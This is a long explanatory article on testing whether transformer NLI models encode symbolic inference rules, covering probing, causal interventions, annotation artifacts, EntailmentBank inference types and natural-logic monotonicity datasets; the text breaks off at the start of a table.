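# Do Transformer Models for Natural Language Inference Encode Symbolic Inference Patterns, and How Can This Be Tested?

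## Natural language inference, hidden states and what it means to encode a rule

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of working out what follows from given sentences. Transformers, the kind of neural network used in current language models, do it best. Many of these inferences have a form that can be written in one line. For example, if a heron is a kind of bird and a bird has feathers, then a heron has feathers. The inference stays valid when other words consistently replace "heron", "bird" and "feathers". A transformer trained on enough English will usually produce the conclusion about herons. It may do so by applying the rule, or because "heron" and "feathers" often appear together in its training text, and we cannot tell which from the answer alone. Researchers therefore record and alter the numbers inside the network while it runs.

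### The two forms of the task

In its labelling form, NLI takes a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definitions: the hypothesis is an entailment if it is definitely true given the premise, neutral if it might be true, and a contradiction if it is definitely not true. The guidelines for SNLI, a large NLI dataset built on photo captions, include an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. These labels follow ordinary reading rather than strict logic. Two dogs in a field do not rule out other pets on a couch, so the last label holds only if both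 sentences describe the same scene.

In the writing form, the model receives two premises and must produce a conclusion. *Guiding Natural Language Inference through Lexical Inference Types* (Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) gives the premises "a scar on the knee is a kind of scar" and "a scar is an acquired characteristic", which imply that a scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic. This conclusion replaces a term in one premise with a term from the other, a pattern called substitution. Other patterns include conjunction, which joins the two premises with "and" or "or", and specification, which inserts material from one premise into the other to make it more specific.

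### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in sequence. The model described in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is typical, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "scar" can take in information from "knee" a few words away. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out, a change that a researcher makes at one layer therefore carries forward to every later layer.

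A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. A model with 32 layers produces 320 hidden states for ten tokens, and a researcher can save or replace any of them.

We can picture a hidden state *h* as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, called the latent space. A direction in that space is a vector *v* of length 1, and the dot product *v·h* (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) gives the amount of *h* that lies along it. If that number is high whenever a sentence contains a negation and low otherwise, then *v* is a direction for negation. Several directions together span a subspace. If the columns of a matrix *B* are *k* perpendicular directions, the part of *h* inside their subspace is *BBᵀh* and the rest is *h − BBᵀh*. A researcher can read the first part, delete it, or replace it with the corresponding part from another input, without changing the rest.

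The relevant directions seldom line up with the 4,096 original axes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that had learned to compare pairs of objects for sameness. Researchers could not match the steps of the comparison to groups of individual units, but they could after rotating the axes of a hidden layer. The linear representation hypothesis assumes that concepts lie along directions or in linear subspaces, and it has failed in some small networks. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear form in pretrained large language models.

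Transformers come in three types, and NLI experiments have used all of them.

| Type | Examples | What a token's hidden state can draw on | Where the NLI answer comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BERT, RoBERTa | All tokens, before and after it | A small classifier attached to the first token's final hidden state |
| Encoder-decoder | T5 | In the encoder, all input tokens; in the decoder, the encoder's result and the words written so far | A written sentence |
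| Decoder-only | GPT, Llama, Qwen | Itself and earlier tokens only | The next token after the prompt |

The type of model determines where a researcher should look for a comparison of the premise and hypothesis. In a decoder-only model that reads the premise first, the hidden states over the premise cannot contain information about the hypothesis, so any comparison must take place at the hypothesis or later. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) therefore examine the decoder-only models Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini at the last token of the claim and at the token after the word "Answer:". In BERT, the comparison could take place over any word of either sentence.

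Encoders and decoder-only models are also trained differently. BERT usually learns first to fill in masked words, and engineers then train it together with its classifier on labelled examples of the task (Harding, 2023, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*). A decoder-only model learns to predict the next word and can often do a task from a prompt, with no further training. An encoder trained on an NLI dataset has therefore had ample opportunity to learn whatever regularities that dataset contains.

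### Why a correct label proves little

Those regularities can be strong. To build SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, which covers more genres, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the same baseline.

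Because they wrote under time pressure, workers left clues to the label in their sentences, known as annotation artifacts. To produce an entailment, they made the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or an exact number to "some". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause. For a contradiction, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or described someone as sleeping. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral.

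Full NLI models of the time, which did have the premise, also benefited from these word cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which fastText had classified correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. None of those systems was a transformer, but a transformer later showed the same problem. In 2025, *Don't Learn, Ground* tested RoBERTa with premises that carried no useful information. The gap used to measure the model's dependence on the hypothesis was 23.3 percentage points, and its accuracy on hard hypotheses fell below chance, as one would expect if word cues were pulling it towards the wrong label.

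How well hypothesis-only models do depends on the dataset. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues found that these models beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten NLI datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019). *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found artifacts in hypotheses written by language models as well. But on the data in *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025), hypothesis-only models did far worse than models given both the premise and the hypothesis.

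An example that contains an artifact can still be valid. A dog is an animal, and a model could label that item correctly by making the inference the dataset was meant to test. But the hypothesis-only score shows that a model can also score highly on such a dataset without making any inference.

### Four claims about encoding a rule

"The model encodes the rule" can mean several things, and machine learning papers use "represent" loosely enough to cover any internal vector. Philosophers have been stricter. Harding requires that the internal state carry information about a property, that the system use this information for the task, and that the state be capable of getting the property wrong. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, similarly separate states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. For inference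 patterns, the following four claims, in rising order of strength, cover the ground:

1. The model's answers fit the pattern.
2. The pattern can be decoded from the hidden states. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on those states, predicts it correctly.
3. The model uses what the probe decodes. Altering that part of the hidden state changes the answer in the way the pattern predicts.
4. The same internal variable serves across different contents, and combines with other variables as a rule would require.

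An invented example shows how each can hold without the next. Suppose a model reads two premises and either writes a conclusion or outputs "nothing follows". The test pairs "a heron is a kind of bird" with either "a bird has feathers" or "a fish has scales". A program applying substitution would check whether the category in one premise is the subject of the other. The result of that check, here called the link, is yes for the feathers pair and no for the scales pair.

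In the first hypothetical case, the model only measures how strongly the animal and the property are associated in its training text. Herons are associated with feathers and not with scales, so every answer is right and claim 1 holds, although no hidden state contains the link. A carelessly designed probe might still seem to find the link, because link and association agree on every item in this test. The probe would fail on "a bird has wheels", where the link holds but the association is weak.

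Suppose an early layer also marks whether a category word has occurred before. "Bird" repeats exactly when the link holds, so a probe can use this mark to read the link correctly for feathers, wheels and made-up words, and claim 2 is true. But if the later layers still compute the answer from the association, deleting the mark doesn't change the answer, and claim 3 is false.

Suppose instead that the later layers do depend on the mark, so that switching it from yes to no changes "a heron has feathers" to "nothing follows", as claim 3 predicts. Claim 4 can still fail. The mark might work only for animals, while the model answers questions about minerals using separate associations. A "no" copied from a heron prompt would then have no effect in a prompt about quartz. Or the mark might control a single step but have no effect when the conclusion has to serve as a premise for another step.

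Real networks show the same kind of gap. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of about 0.67 between its predictions and the truth on harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner cut accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. This looks like claim 2 without claim 3. But when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs to the attention calculation, they found that the decoded directions did help to form the crucial link. A finding that a model does not use some information therefore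 applies only to the kind of removal tested.

Doan and colleagues' result falls between claims 3 and 4. They found a subspace in Qwen3-8B for whether an assumption and a claim agree in polarity (both affirmed or both negated). Swapping its contents between prompts with matching events reversed the answer in 99.9% of the cases where it should have. The subspace, learned on "did not", also worked for wordings such as "failed to". But when the contents came from a prompt whose events did not match, and the answer should have stayed the same, it did so in at most 11% of cases. The model therefore uses the variable across different wordings, but the variable does not behave as a freely reusable component.

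The claims do not strictly build on one another. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in a format the probe cannot read, and the network could still use it. Claim 3 can also hold when the network answers incorrectly. An error is good evidence for it if the variable held the wrong value and correcting that value fixes the output, which is the kind of test Harding proposes.

Claim 4 distinguishes a rule from a switch. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a child who has practiced with shapes and faces and can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child has learned a general procedure, they can apply it to arrows pointing up or down in place of faces. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state represented sameness only for a limited range of things. Much of the published evidence on NLI does not establish claim 4. Zhang and colleagues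 conclude that the inference rule is encoded in the latent space partly because examples of different patterns are separated there, but separation by itself is evidence for claim 2, not claim 4.

### The rival hypothesis: memorised word combinations

A language model could give similar answers from memory. In the simplest version of this idea, it works like a look-up table, matching stored inputs to stored outputs. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes this possibility seriously because a table can reproduce any finite set of input-output pairs that a rule can, and networks with billions of parameters have room for enormous tables. But a table cannot give an answer for an input it has not stored. Yetman cites an experiment on the board game Othello in which researchers withheld a quarter of the game tree from training. The transformer still made legal moves 99.98%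 of the time on ordinary games, including in positions it could not have stored.

A better version of the hypothesis replaces exact matching with similarity. A translation program that has stored the French for "kitten" could give the same word for "kitty" because the two share letter pairs. Similarly, a model could answer a new question about egrets because it resembles stored questions about herons. Yetman replies that sorting inputs by shared features already involves representing those features. That seems right as an answer to someone who denies that language models represent anything, but it is a much weaker objection to the similarity hypothesis, since a model can represent many features of birds and still have no variable for the link between two premises. Good performance on new sentences made of familiar words does not settle whether a model encodes a rule either.

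Some research on "rules" in latent space defines them in a way that is compatible with memorisation. *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs* (2025), for example, defines a rule as a memorised input-output pattern and leaves generalisation for later work.

There is direct evidence that transformers can do more than this. In one experiment in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a network of about 180,000 parameters had to infer two operations on binary numbers from a worked example, then apply them to a new number. Training included all but one of the 49 ordered pairs that seven operations allow. When the experimenters substituted inputs that implied a different operation, the model identified the new one in 77% to 100% of cases. The task is much simpler than English, where words carry associations, and a network that can learn a rule may not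 need to if those associations already give the right answer. Geiger and colleagues also point to evidence that general solutions can replace memorised ones during training, so a single model may well answer by rule for some contents and from memory for others.

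## Defining and labelling the inference patterns

Before testing whether a model has an inference pattern, a researcher has to define the pattern precisely enough that two people would agree on which conclusions fit it. The heron example is an easy case of substitution, but real explanations are messier. NLI researchers have defined patterns either by naming the transformation that leads from the premises to the conclusion or by giving a rule that computes the correct label from a few properties of the sentences.

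### EntailmentBank

Most work that names transformations uses EntailmentBank, a dataset of explanations for grade-school science questions. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) arranges each explanation as a tree. The leaves are simple facts, mainly from an earlier corpus called WorldTree. Each step combines facts, typically two, into a new sentence, and the last step reaches the answer. Three trained annotators wrote 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps in total, spending about 20 minutes on each question.

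Under the guidelines, annotators had to make one inference per step, such as joining two facts or applying one rule. This makes the dataset useful for studying patterns, since each step should contain only one transformation. But the standard for a good step was informal, requiring only that the conclusion be something "a person would typically infer" from the premises.

Dalvi and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 steps into six broad categories. Zhang and colleagues then labelled 5,134 steps, each with two premises and one conclusion, using narrower types that they defined on graphs.

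### Sentences as graphs

The graphs use Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation for the meaning of a sentence. Nodes stand for concepts, and labelled edges stand for the relations between them. Some differences in wording do not affect the graph. For example, *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) explains that an active sentence and its passive version have the same graph.

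*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gives the example "The boy wants to go". The top node of its graph is want-01, where the number identifies one sense of the verb. An :ARG0 edge leads to the boy, who does the wanting, and an :ARG1 edge leads to what he wants, which is to go. "The boy does not want to go" has the same graph with an extra :polarity edge for the negation. The verb "want" is a predicate, "boy" is one of its arguments, and a predicate and its arguments together form a frame.

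In the scar example, the simplified graphs for the premise "a scar is an acquired characteristic" and for the conclusion about a scar on the knee are:

```
Premise:     (characteristic  :ARG1-of acquire-01
                              :domain  scar)

Conclusion:  (characteristic  :ARG1-of acquire-01
                              :domain  (scar :location knee))
```

The :domain edge points to what the sentence describes, and ":ARG1-of acquire-01" means that the characteristic is acquired. The graphs differ only under :domain, where "scar on the knee" replaces "scar". The other premise justifies this substitution because it connects the two terms with "is a kind of".

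More generally, let *G* be the graph of one premise and let *a* be a subgraph of *G*. If the other premise connects *a* to a subgraph *b*, the conclusion is *G* with *a* replaced by *b*, written *G*[*a* := *b*]. This definition also covers the example of herons and birds.

### The types and their shares

Zhang and colleagues defined ten types and put the remaining steps in an "unknown" class.

| Type | Share of steps | Premises | Conclusion |
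|---|---|---|---|
| Argument substitution | 19% | A scar on the knee is a kind of scar; a scar is an acquired characteristic | A scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic |
| Predicate substitution | 5% | Food contains nutrients and energy for living things; to contain something can mean to store it | Food stores nutrients and energy for living things |
| Frame substitution | 20% | The formation of diamonds requires intense pressure; the pressure is intense deep below the earth's crust | Diamonds form deep below the earth's crust |
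| Conditional frame insertion or substitution | 12% | If something is renewable, it is not a fossil; fuel wood is a renewable resource | Wood is not a fossil fuel |
| Argument insertion (specification) | 18% | Solar energy comes from the sun; solar energy is a kind of energy | Solar energy is a kind of energy that comes from the sun |
| Frame conjunction | 6% | Photosynthesis stores energy; respiration releases energy | Photosynthesis stores energy and respiration releases energy |
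| Generalisation | 1% | Rock is a hard material; granite is a hard material | Granite is a kind of rock |
| Property inheritance | 0.4% | Blacktop is made of asphalt concrete; asphalt has a smooth surface | Blacktop has a smooth surface |
| Example | 0.9% | Raccoons can use a shelter for living in; some raccoons live in hollow logs | An example of a shelter is a raccoon living in a hollow log |
| If-then | 0.8% | An optical telescope needs visible light; clouds or dust block visible light | If there are clouds or dust, the telescope cannot be used |
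| Unknown | 16% | Spiral is a kind of shape; galaxies can be classified by shape | A spiral galaxy is a type of galaxy |

The three main kinds of substitution make up 44% of the steps. Argument substitution exchanges one term for another, and predicate substitution exchanges one verb for another. Frame substitution is less well defined. In the diamond example, EntailmentBank's conclusion is that the formation "occurs" deep below the crust. Neither premise contains that verb, so a program that only exchanged subgraphs could not have written the conclusion.

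The shares also depend on how the types are defined. Dalvi and colleagues found that about a third of their 100 steps applied a specific rule given in one of the premises. The closest type in the newer scheme, the conditional frame, covers only 12%. Sampling error on 100 steps is about nine percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap. The shares probably differ because the newer type requires an explicit "if", so other uses of a rule fall under substitution or insertion.

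The rare types have too few examples for most experiments. Property inheritance accounts for only about 20 steps. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that keeps the ten types, holds out a fifth of the data for testing, which would leave about four examples of property inheritance.

### How the annotators assigned a type

Two annotators with postgraduate-level backgrounds in computational linguistics labelled the data using graphs from an existing AMR parser. One chose the transformation for each step and the other checked and refined the choice, and they went through the data twice. Because they worked towards consensus, we cannot tell from their labels how often two people working separately would choose the same transformation.

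The written procedure starts by finding the premise most similar to the conclusion, here called the base. It then applies these checks in order:

1. If the conclusion has the same graph as one of the premises, the step is a "premise copy", and no inference has taken place.
2. If the base and the conclusion differ by one word, the step is predicate substitution when that word is a verb and argument substitution otherwise.
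3. If the conclusion has an argument that comes from the other premise, the annotator looks at how it got there. A :condition edge between the two premises' top nodes makes the step a conditional frame. Otherwise, a noun makes it argument substitution, or property inheritance if the other premise is about what something is made of. Anything larger is frame substitution.
4. If the conclusion contains both premise graphs, or joins their subjects with "and", it is frame conjunction.
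5. If it contains the base plus some extra material, it is argument insertion. This includes cases where the extra material is a whole phrase, such as "that comes from the sun".
6. If it creates a new :domain relation between a concept from each premise, it is generalisation. Whatever is left is unknown.

The annotators could ignore edges for details such as time and manner when comparing graphs.

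When an inference fits two patterns, its label depends on which one the procedure checks for first. "A scar is an acquired characteristic" becomes "a scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic" either by replacing "scar" with "scar on the knee", which is substitution, or by inserting "on the knee", which the scheme calls argument insertion. The procedure checks for substitution first, so it labels the step substitution. A model could therefore handle such inferences perfectly well and still have no internal distinction that matches their labels.

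### Problems with the labels

The roughly 820 steps in the unknown class do not share a transformation. Some need knowledge that neither premise contains, while others follow no consistent operation on the graphs. If a classifier can separate them from the rest, it has detected some feature of those sentences, but not an inference pattern. Excluding them is reasonable, but any result then applies only to the more regular 84% of the data.

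Some types depend on a keyword. A step belongs to the example type if its conclusion contains the word "example" and neither premise does. The if-then type applies the same rule to an if-then structure. Zhang and colleagues used these cues because they could not find a systematic graph operation for these steps. A text search could assign either label without comparing the premises.

Surface phrases are a bigger problem because they affect the common types as well. In argument substitution, "is a kind of" or "is a source of" usually connects the terms. Predicate substitution tends to come with "can mean to", and conditional frames with "if". A probe that predicts the type from a hidden state might only be detecting these phrases.

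One remedy is to keep the phrase and change how the premises fit together. For example, "solar energy is a kind of energy" combines with "solar energy comes from the sun" to give the insertion in the table, and with "energy can heat water" to give "solar energy can heat water" by substitution. Both pairs contain "is a kind of", so a model cannot identify the inference type from that phrase alone. The pairs differ in whether the premises have the same subject or the category in one is the subject of the other.

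Labelling is also difficult because two premises can support several conclusions. Any two statements can be joined with "and", so the scar premises permit a conjunction as well as a substitution. When Zhang and colleagues gave a trained T5 model the blacktop premises with different type labels, it generated "blacktop has a smooth surface" for one label and a conditional sentence about asphalt and blacktop for another. EntailmentBank records only the conclusion that its annotator needed for the rest of the tree. The inference type therefore depends on both the premises and the conclusion. Before a model begins generating a conclusion, its hidden states can encode at most which patterns are available and which one it is likely to use.

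### Many explanations are not valid arguments

A step can fit a type and still be a bad inference. The table's example of generalisation is that granite is a kind of rock because both are hard, but by the same reasoning steel would be a kind of rock. The diamond example needs the extra premise that the pressure is not intense enough anywhere else.

*Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas, 2021) measured how common such gaps are. Annotators translated about 100 explanations from each of three datasets, including WorldTree, into first-order logic (logic with "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not") and judged whether each conclusion followed. On average, 58% of the explanations were invalid, and 61% were invalid in WorldTree. The most common fault in WorldTree was a missing premise that most readers would accept, which affected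 39% of the explanations sampled from it. Another 6% contained outright logical errors, and in 16% the annotators could find no argument to repair.

One of their examples is an explanation of why changes in the environment do not affect a bean plant's seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is an inherited characteristic, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. The last statement does not rule out that the environment also affects inherited characteristics, so we have to read it as "affects only acquired characteristics". Even then, because the question was about *changes* in the environment, the argument needs a premise that if a change in something affects a trait, the thing itself affects the trait. Valentino and colleagues allowed the "only" reading and classified the explanation as missing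 a plausible premise.

These percentages are rough, since two annotators agreed on the class of only 70% of the WorldTree items they both labelled. The percentages also describe whole explanations, and EntailmentBank's individual steps may well be better, because EntailmentBank instructed its writers to spell out all the knowledge a young child would need.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, translated each sentence in EntailmentBank steps into logic separately and tested whether an automatic theorem prover could derive the conclusions. The prover succeeded on 0.0% of the steps with rule-based translations from AMR graphs, 2.9% with translations by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 7.4% with translations by a T5 model trained for the purpose.

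Much of the failure came from the translation, so the results do not show that over 90% of the steps are invalid. The translators often gave the same concept different names in different sentences, which prevents a proof. When Lee and colleagues let the prover choose among 16 translations of each sentence from the trained model, the success rate rose to 32.8%. The experiment does show, however, that proving the steps takes much more than an AMR graph for every sentence.

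Zhang and colleagues designed their types with this problem in mind, citing the findings on invalid explanations as a reason to describe transformations instead of treating the steps as pure logic. That is a sensible way to describe the data, but a test that used the steps unchanged would penalise a model for correctly rejecting a poor one. The tester has to remove such steps or write new ones.

### Natural logic: two variables that fix the label

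Natural logic is an older approach that works directly on sentences and determines when one word can validly replace another. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the label depends on two variables.

One is the relation between the words. "Dog" is more specific than "animal" because every dog is an animal. We write this as dog ⊑ animal. The other is the monotonicity of the context, which is the sentence with a blank where the word goes. We can treat the context as a function *f* that turns a word *X* into a sentence *f*(*X*). Suppose *X* ⊑ *Y*. An upward context preserves this relation, so *f*(*X*) entails *f*(*Y*). A downward context reverses it, so *f*(*Y*) entails *f*(*X*).

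"There is a dog in the garden" entails "There is an animal in the garden", so this context is upward. The reverse inference fails because the animal might be a cat. Replacing "a" with "no" switches the direction of entailment. "There is no animal in the garden" entails "There is no dog in the garden", but the reverse fails because a garden without dogs could still have a cat in it.

| Word in the premise → word in the hypothesis | Upward context ("There is a ___ in the garden") | Downward context ("There is no ___ in the garden") |
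|---|---|---|
| More specific → more general (dog → animal) | Entailment | No entailment |
| More general → more specific (animal → dog) | No entailment | Entailment |
| Neither includes the other (dog → cat) | No entailment | No entailment |

This table also shows when argument substitution is valid. In the scar example, "a scar on the knee is a kind of scar" states the word relation. "A ___ is an acquired characteristic" is a downward context if we read it as a claim about all scars, so "scar" can be replaced with something more specific. In "the nurse photographed a scar", the context is upward, so it does not follow that the nurse photographed a scar on the knee. The graph operation is the same in both cases, and the definition of argument substitution has no condition on the context to distinguish them.

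Many science facts have exceptions, which complicates tests for substitution. "A bird can fly" and "a penguin is a kind of bird" fit the pattern, but the conclusion that a penguin can fly is false. A test should therefore use statements that hold without exception, or ask explicitly what follows if the premises are true.

### How NLI_XY is built

Rozanova and colleagues built the NLI_XY dataset around the two variables. They took contexts from two existing collections of monotonicity examples, MED and HELP, and replaced the changing noun with a blank. Words such as "every" and "no" stayed in the context because they help determine its monotonicity. To fill the blanks, the researchers used single-word pairs from the MoNLI dataset and a small handmade set of pairs with longer phrases, such as "brown sugar" and "sugar". They combined pairs and contexts wherever the grammar allowed. In one item,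 "I did not eat any fruit for breakfast" entails "I did not eat any raspberries for breakfast".

The contexts and word pairs were divided into training, development and test sets before being combined, so none from training appear in the test set, and memorising them does not help there. The training set has 2,894 items, the development set 2,436 and the test set 5,356.

The design balances the two variables well in the test set. Always answering "no entailment" would be correct 59.5% of the time. Using only the monotonicity would not improve on that, and using only the word relation would raise accuracy to at most 60.2%. A model would have to combine the two to do much better. In SNLI, by contrast, the word "no" in a hypothesis was a clue to the label. Some cues may remain in NLI_XY, since a model could infer from the hypothesis alone that a word like "animal" is probably the more general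 of the pair.

Combining words and contexts mechanically also produces odd sentences, such as "I did not swim in a person", which implies "I did not swim in an Irishman". Rozanova and colleagues kept such items because the logic still holds. The items help test whether a model follows a rule or relies on word associations, since few texts are likely to mention swimming in people. But a model might fail on them because the sentences are so strange, even if it follows the rule in ordinary English. The researchers left open whether we should expect systematic behaviour on such sentences.

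### What a fixed output makes testable

When two known variables determine the label, a researcher can predict the result of changing either one inside the model. Suppose the premise is about a dog, the hypothesis is about an animal, and the context is upward monotone. The correct label is "entailment". If the researcher changes only the model's internal value for monotonicity, the model's answer should become "no entailment".

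That result would be weak evidence by itself, because damaging the hidden state might also produce "no entailment". But other results should follow from the table. If the premise is about an animal and the hypothesis about a dog, the same change should turn "no entailment" into "entailment". For a dog and a cat, it should have no effect. Random damage is unlikely to produce all three results.

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) chose natural logic for this reason in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*. Earlier researchers had removed linguistic features from hidden states without knowing whether or how the task should depend on them. If the model's answers did not change, they could not tell whether the feature was irrelevant or the removal method had failed. In NLI_XY, the correct label must depend on both variables, so if a model still answers correctly after both have supposedly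 been removed, there is good reason to suspect the removal method.

The EntailmentBank types do not give such exact predictions. If a researcher changes a model's internal state from "argument substitution" to "frame conjunction", the conclusion should join the premises in some way, but many sentences would do that, so someone has to judge whether the output is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues note that measuring this kind of control properly would need a new dataset that lists the valid conclusions for each set of premises and each inference type.

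Natural logic is narrower, however. NLI_XY covers the replacement of one noun or noun phrase, but not conclusions that join two premises. To test substitution with the same precision, we can treat the parts of *G*[*a* := *b*] as variables: the premise *G*, the term *a* to be replaced, the replacement *b*, and the link between the premises. If the link is absent, the correct output is "nothing follows". If it is present and the researcher changes only *b*, from "scar on the knee" to "scar on the elbow", the model should write "a scar on the elbow is an acquired characteristic".

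## Checking that the model's answers follow the pattern

Before searching a model's hidden states for a rule, a tester should check that the model's answers fit the rule. If it labels monotonicity items no better than chance, it isn't using the rule successfully, and there is little behavior to explain by examining its hidden states. If it does well, it may still be using a shortcut, but changing the input is an easy way to rule out many shortcuts.

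A failed test shows only that the rule does not control the model's answer. The model may still have something like the rule inside it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models often answered questions about negation wrongly even though some of their components processed the negation correctly. Attention in the late layers favoured simple shortcuts, and disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy.

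### Minimal pairs and held-out content

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. To test substitution, we can combine "a heron is a kind of bird" with "a bird has feathers" in one input and with "a fish has feathers" in the other. Nothing about herons follows from the second input. A model that still concludes that a heron has feathers is probably relying on the association between "heron" and "feathers", which is equally strong in both inputs.

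Testers also need a held-out split, in which content from training never appears in the test with the same pattern. Otherwise, a model that has seen the substitution about herons and feathers could answer from memory. NLI_XY has such a split. Testers usually cannot search the training data of large language models, so invented words and unlikely combinations are safer for testing them.

### Early tests: HANS, MED and HELP

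Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS in 2019 to catch NLI models that rely on word overlap. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) lists its three target shortcuts:

- **Lexical overlap:** accepting any hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives the example "The judge and the president advised the scientist", which does not entail "The scientist advised the judge".
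- **Subsequence:** accepting any unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "the driver slept" from "the nurse near the driver slept".
- **Constituent:** accepting any complete clause inside the premise, such as "the driver slept" from "if the driver slept, the nurse left".

Half of the HANS items are entailments, so a model that predicts entailment whenever the words overlap scores 50%. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT trained on MultiNLI (MNLI) scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. On the HANS items with lexical overlap but no entailment, it scored 9.5%. Retraining BERT to discourage the shortcuts identified in the paper raised its score on those items to 54.3%, though results varied widely between training runs. Its MNLI score fell by less than one point.

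Also in 2019, Hitomi Yanaka and colleagues released two monotonicity datasets, MED for testing and HELP for training. MED has 5,382 items. According to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), 3,272 are downward, 1,818 are upward and 292 are neither. Chen and Gao (2023), in *Monotonicity Reasoning in the Age of Neural Foundation Models*, list scores for BERT trained on MultiNLI: 82.7% on the upward items and 22.8% on the downward ones. Guessing between two labels would score much higher than 22.8%, so BERT was probably treating downward contexts as upward, which most MultiNLI examples are. With HELP added to the training data, BERT scored 70.3% on downward items and 76.0% on upward ones.

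A few labels in such tests are open to dispute. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) points out that linguists disagree about the monotonicity of "only" and "many". For example, "only Maria bought fruit" seems to entail "only Maria bought pears", but the entailment fails if Maria bought apples and nobody bought pears. These words are best left out of a test for a rule.

### RoBERTa on NLI_XY

In their 2023 probing study, Rozanova and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored about 57% on NLI_XY when trained on MultiNLI, and about 80% after further training on HELP. Their original paper on NLI_XY gives 59.0% and 80.7% for the same comparison.

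A score of 57% is worse than always answering "no entailment", which would score 59.5%. RoBERTa's errors are consistent with judging word relations correctly but treating every context as upward. Rozanova and colleagues sorted the errors by context and word pair and found that models trained on MultiNLI consistently followed the word relation and ignored whether the context was downward.

Part of what RoBERTa learned from HELP seems tied to the way HELP was built. The model scored 97.6% on HELP items with contexts it had not seen in training, about 17 points more than on NLI_XY. A smaller BERT model trained on SNLI fell from 49.1% to 44.8% on NLI_XY after training on HELP.

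### Measuring sensitivity and robustness

An accuracy score does not show which part of the input changed the model's answer. To test this, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas replaced either the context or the word pair in NLI_XY items (*Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, 2023). They published an extended version, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, in 2024.

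Their causal diagram separates the routes by which the input should affect the answer from the routes by which it should not:

```
Wanted:
  context C   → monotonicity M ─┐
                                ├→ correct label G → model's answer Y
  word pair W → relation R ─────┘

Unwanted:
  context C   → its wording S → Y
  word pair W → its wording T → Y
  M → Y and R → Y directly, without combining them in G
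```

A model might, for instance, answer "no entailment" whenever it sees "not", which would be an effect of *S*. Or it might recognise a downward context and then always answer "no entailment", which would be a direct effect of *M*.

The researchers sampled 400 starting items and paired them with altered versions. For each pair (*n*, *n′*), let CP(*n*, *n′*) be 1 if the model's answer changes and 0 if it stays the same. The effect for a set *I* of pairs is the average:

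effect(*I*) = (1/|*I*|) Σ CP(*n*, *n′*)

When the correct label changes, the average is the total causal effect (TCE), which measures sensitivity and should be close to 1. When the correct label stays the same, the average is the direct causal effect (DCE) of the wording, which should be close to 0. A low DCE means that the model is robust.

| What changes | Example | Correct label | Pairs | Ideal effect |
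|---|---|---|---|---|
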